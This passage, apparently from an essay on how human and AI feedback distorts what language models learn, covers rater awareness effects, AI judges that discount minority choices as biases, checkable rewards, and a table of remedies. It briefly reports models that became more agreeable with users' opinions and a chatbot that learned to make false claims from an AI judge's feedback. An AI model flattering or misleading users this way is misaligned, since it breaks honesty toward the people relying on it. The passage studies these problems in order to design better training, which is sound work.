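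That limit is easier to apply to some biases than to others. Their list includes the sunk cost fallacy, persisting with something because one has already invested in it. A student who finishes a dull course for this reason may be making a mistake, or may value keeping commitments. The judge would have to guess which, and its guess would determine how much the student's view counts.

The method can almost erase a minority opinion. Suppose 25 of 100 raters think an assistant should encourage people to consult their family before a medical decision, and the other 75 disagree. With b fixed at 1, the reward gap is 1.1 in favour of the majority. If the judge treats the minority's choices as biased, using the same values as before, the gap grows to about 5.8. Under the standard choice model, a gap that large corresponds to only three raters in 1,000 holding the minority view.

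Designers can reduce this danger by correcting only errors that don't involve anyone's values, such as position effects. For other suspected biases, they could show raters the objection and let them reconsider. A rater who changes their answer after understanding the Linda puzzle supports the correction, but if a rater understands the objection to their medical choice and still stands by it, the choice should keep its full weight. Companies could also publish how often the judge marks down choices from each group of raters.

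Other changes to the learner involve similar trade-offs. Taking the median of raters' preferences limits exaggeration but can ignore a minority's strong feelings. Learners designed to account for teaching can misinterpret the behaviour of people who aren't teaching.

### Relying less on people

Checkable rewards avoid the awareness effect during scoring, because a program that tests code returns the same result whether or not an AI is learning from it. People still choose the tasks and write the tests, so their judgment affects the process before scoring begins. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human feedback may become less important as such methods spread, but note that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

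Checkable rewards also don't guarantee that a model will behave well in other ways. After training with such rewards, OLMo 3 agreed more with users' opinions.

AI judges can compare answers that no program can check, and they have no personal stake in future recommendations. But they have learned from text and ratings that people produced. Horter and colleagues cite research that language models pick up human cognitive biases from their initial training text, instruction tuning and RLHF. Consistent with this, the two small models they tested gave the unbiased answer only 42.4% and 45.8% of the time before training on any of the simulated choices.

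AI judges can also repeat human raters' mistakes when those mistakes come from the design of the task. In experiments by Liang and colleagues, a chatbot learned to make false claims from an AI judge's immediate feedback. Asking for feedback after the outcome reduced the problem. AI judges can also be worse than people, as they were at judging the flattering answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested.

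Companies often choose an AI judge by how well it agrees with human raters, which can bring back the original distortion. Suppose 60% of people would ordinarily prefer answer A, but only 40% choose it when they know about the training. A judge that picks B will agree with 60% of these informed raters, compared with 40% for a judge that picks A, so the company would select the judge that picks B. That judge could then reproduce the awareness effect even when no human raters are involved. To avoid this, the company would need some judgments from people who don't know about the training for comparison.

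A sensible approach is to have programs grade checkable questions, AI judges make straightforward comparisons, and people decide disputed ones. People would then handle fewer cases, but a larger share of them would involve values. In those cases, raters have the strongest reasons to influence what the AI learns, and mistakes are hardest to tell from disagreements.

The following table matches the main causes of distortion with remedies that could address them and remedies that would miss them.

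| Cause of distortion | Remedies that can help | Remedies that can't |
|---|---|---|
| Raters know that an AI is learning | Compare informed and uninformed groups, then estimate the shift | Collect more choices from informed raters |
| People who refuse consent differ from those who agree | Count refusals and, with permission, survey some of those who refuse | Vary the notice only among people who agreed |
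| Raters exaggerate to get their way | Use a median-based rule | Repeat items, since a rater can exaggerate consistently |
| Raters teach on purpose | Use a teaching-aware learner, if the company knows who is teaching | Ask an AI judge to look for cognitive biases |
| Raters have no opinion | Repeat items and allow "no preference" | Train raters to follow a rule, which hides the problem |
| Wording or order affects the answer | Vary the wording and randomise the order | Ask more people the same question in the same order |
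| Raters make a known reasoning error | Use checkable rewards, or reduce b for suspect choices | Hide the training from raters |
| Raters can't foresee the consequences | Ask again after real or simulated outcomes | Have an AI judge answer before the outcome |
| Raters share fatigue or strain | Record working conditions, vary workloads and repeat items after a rest | Check whether raters agree with each other |
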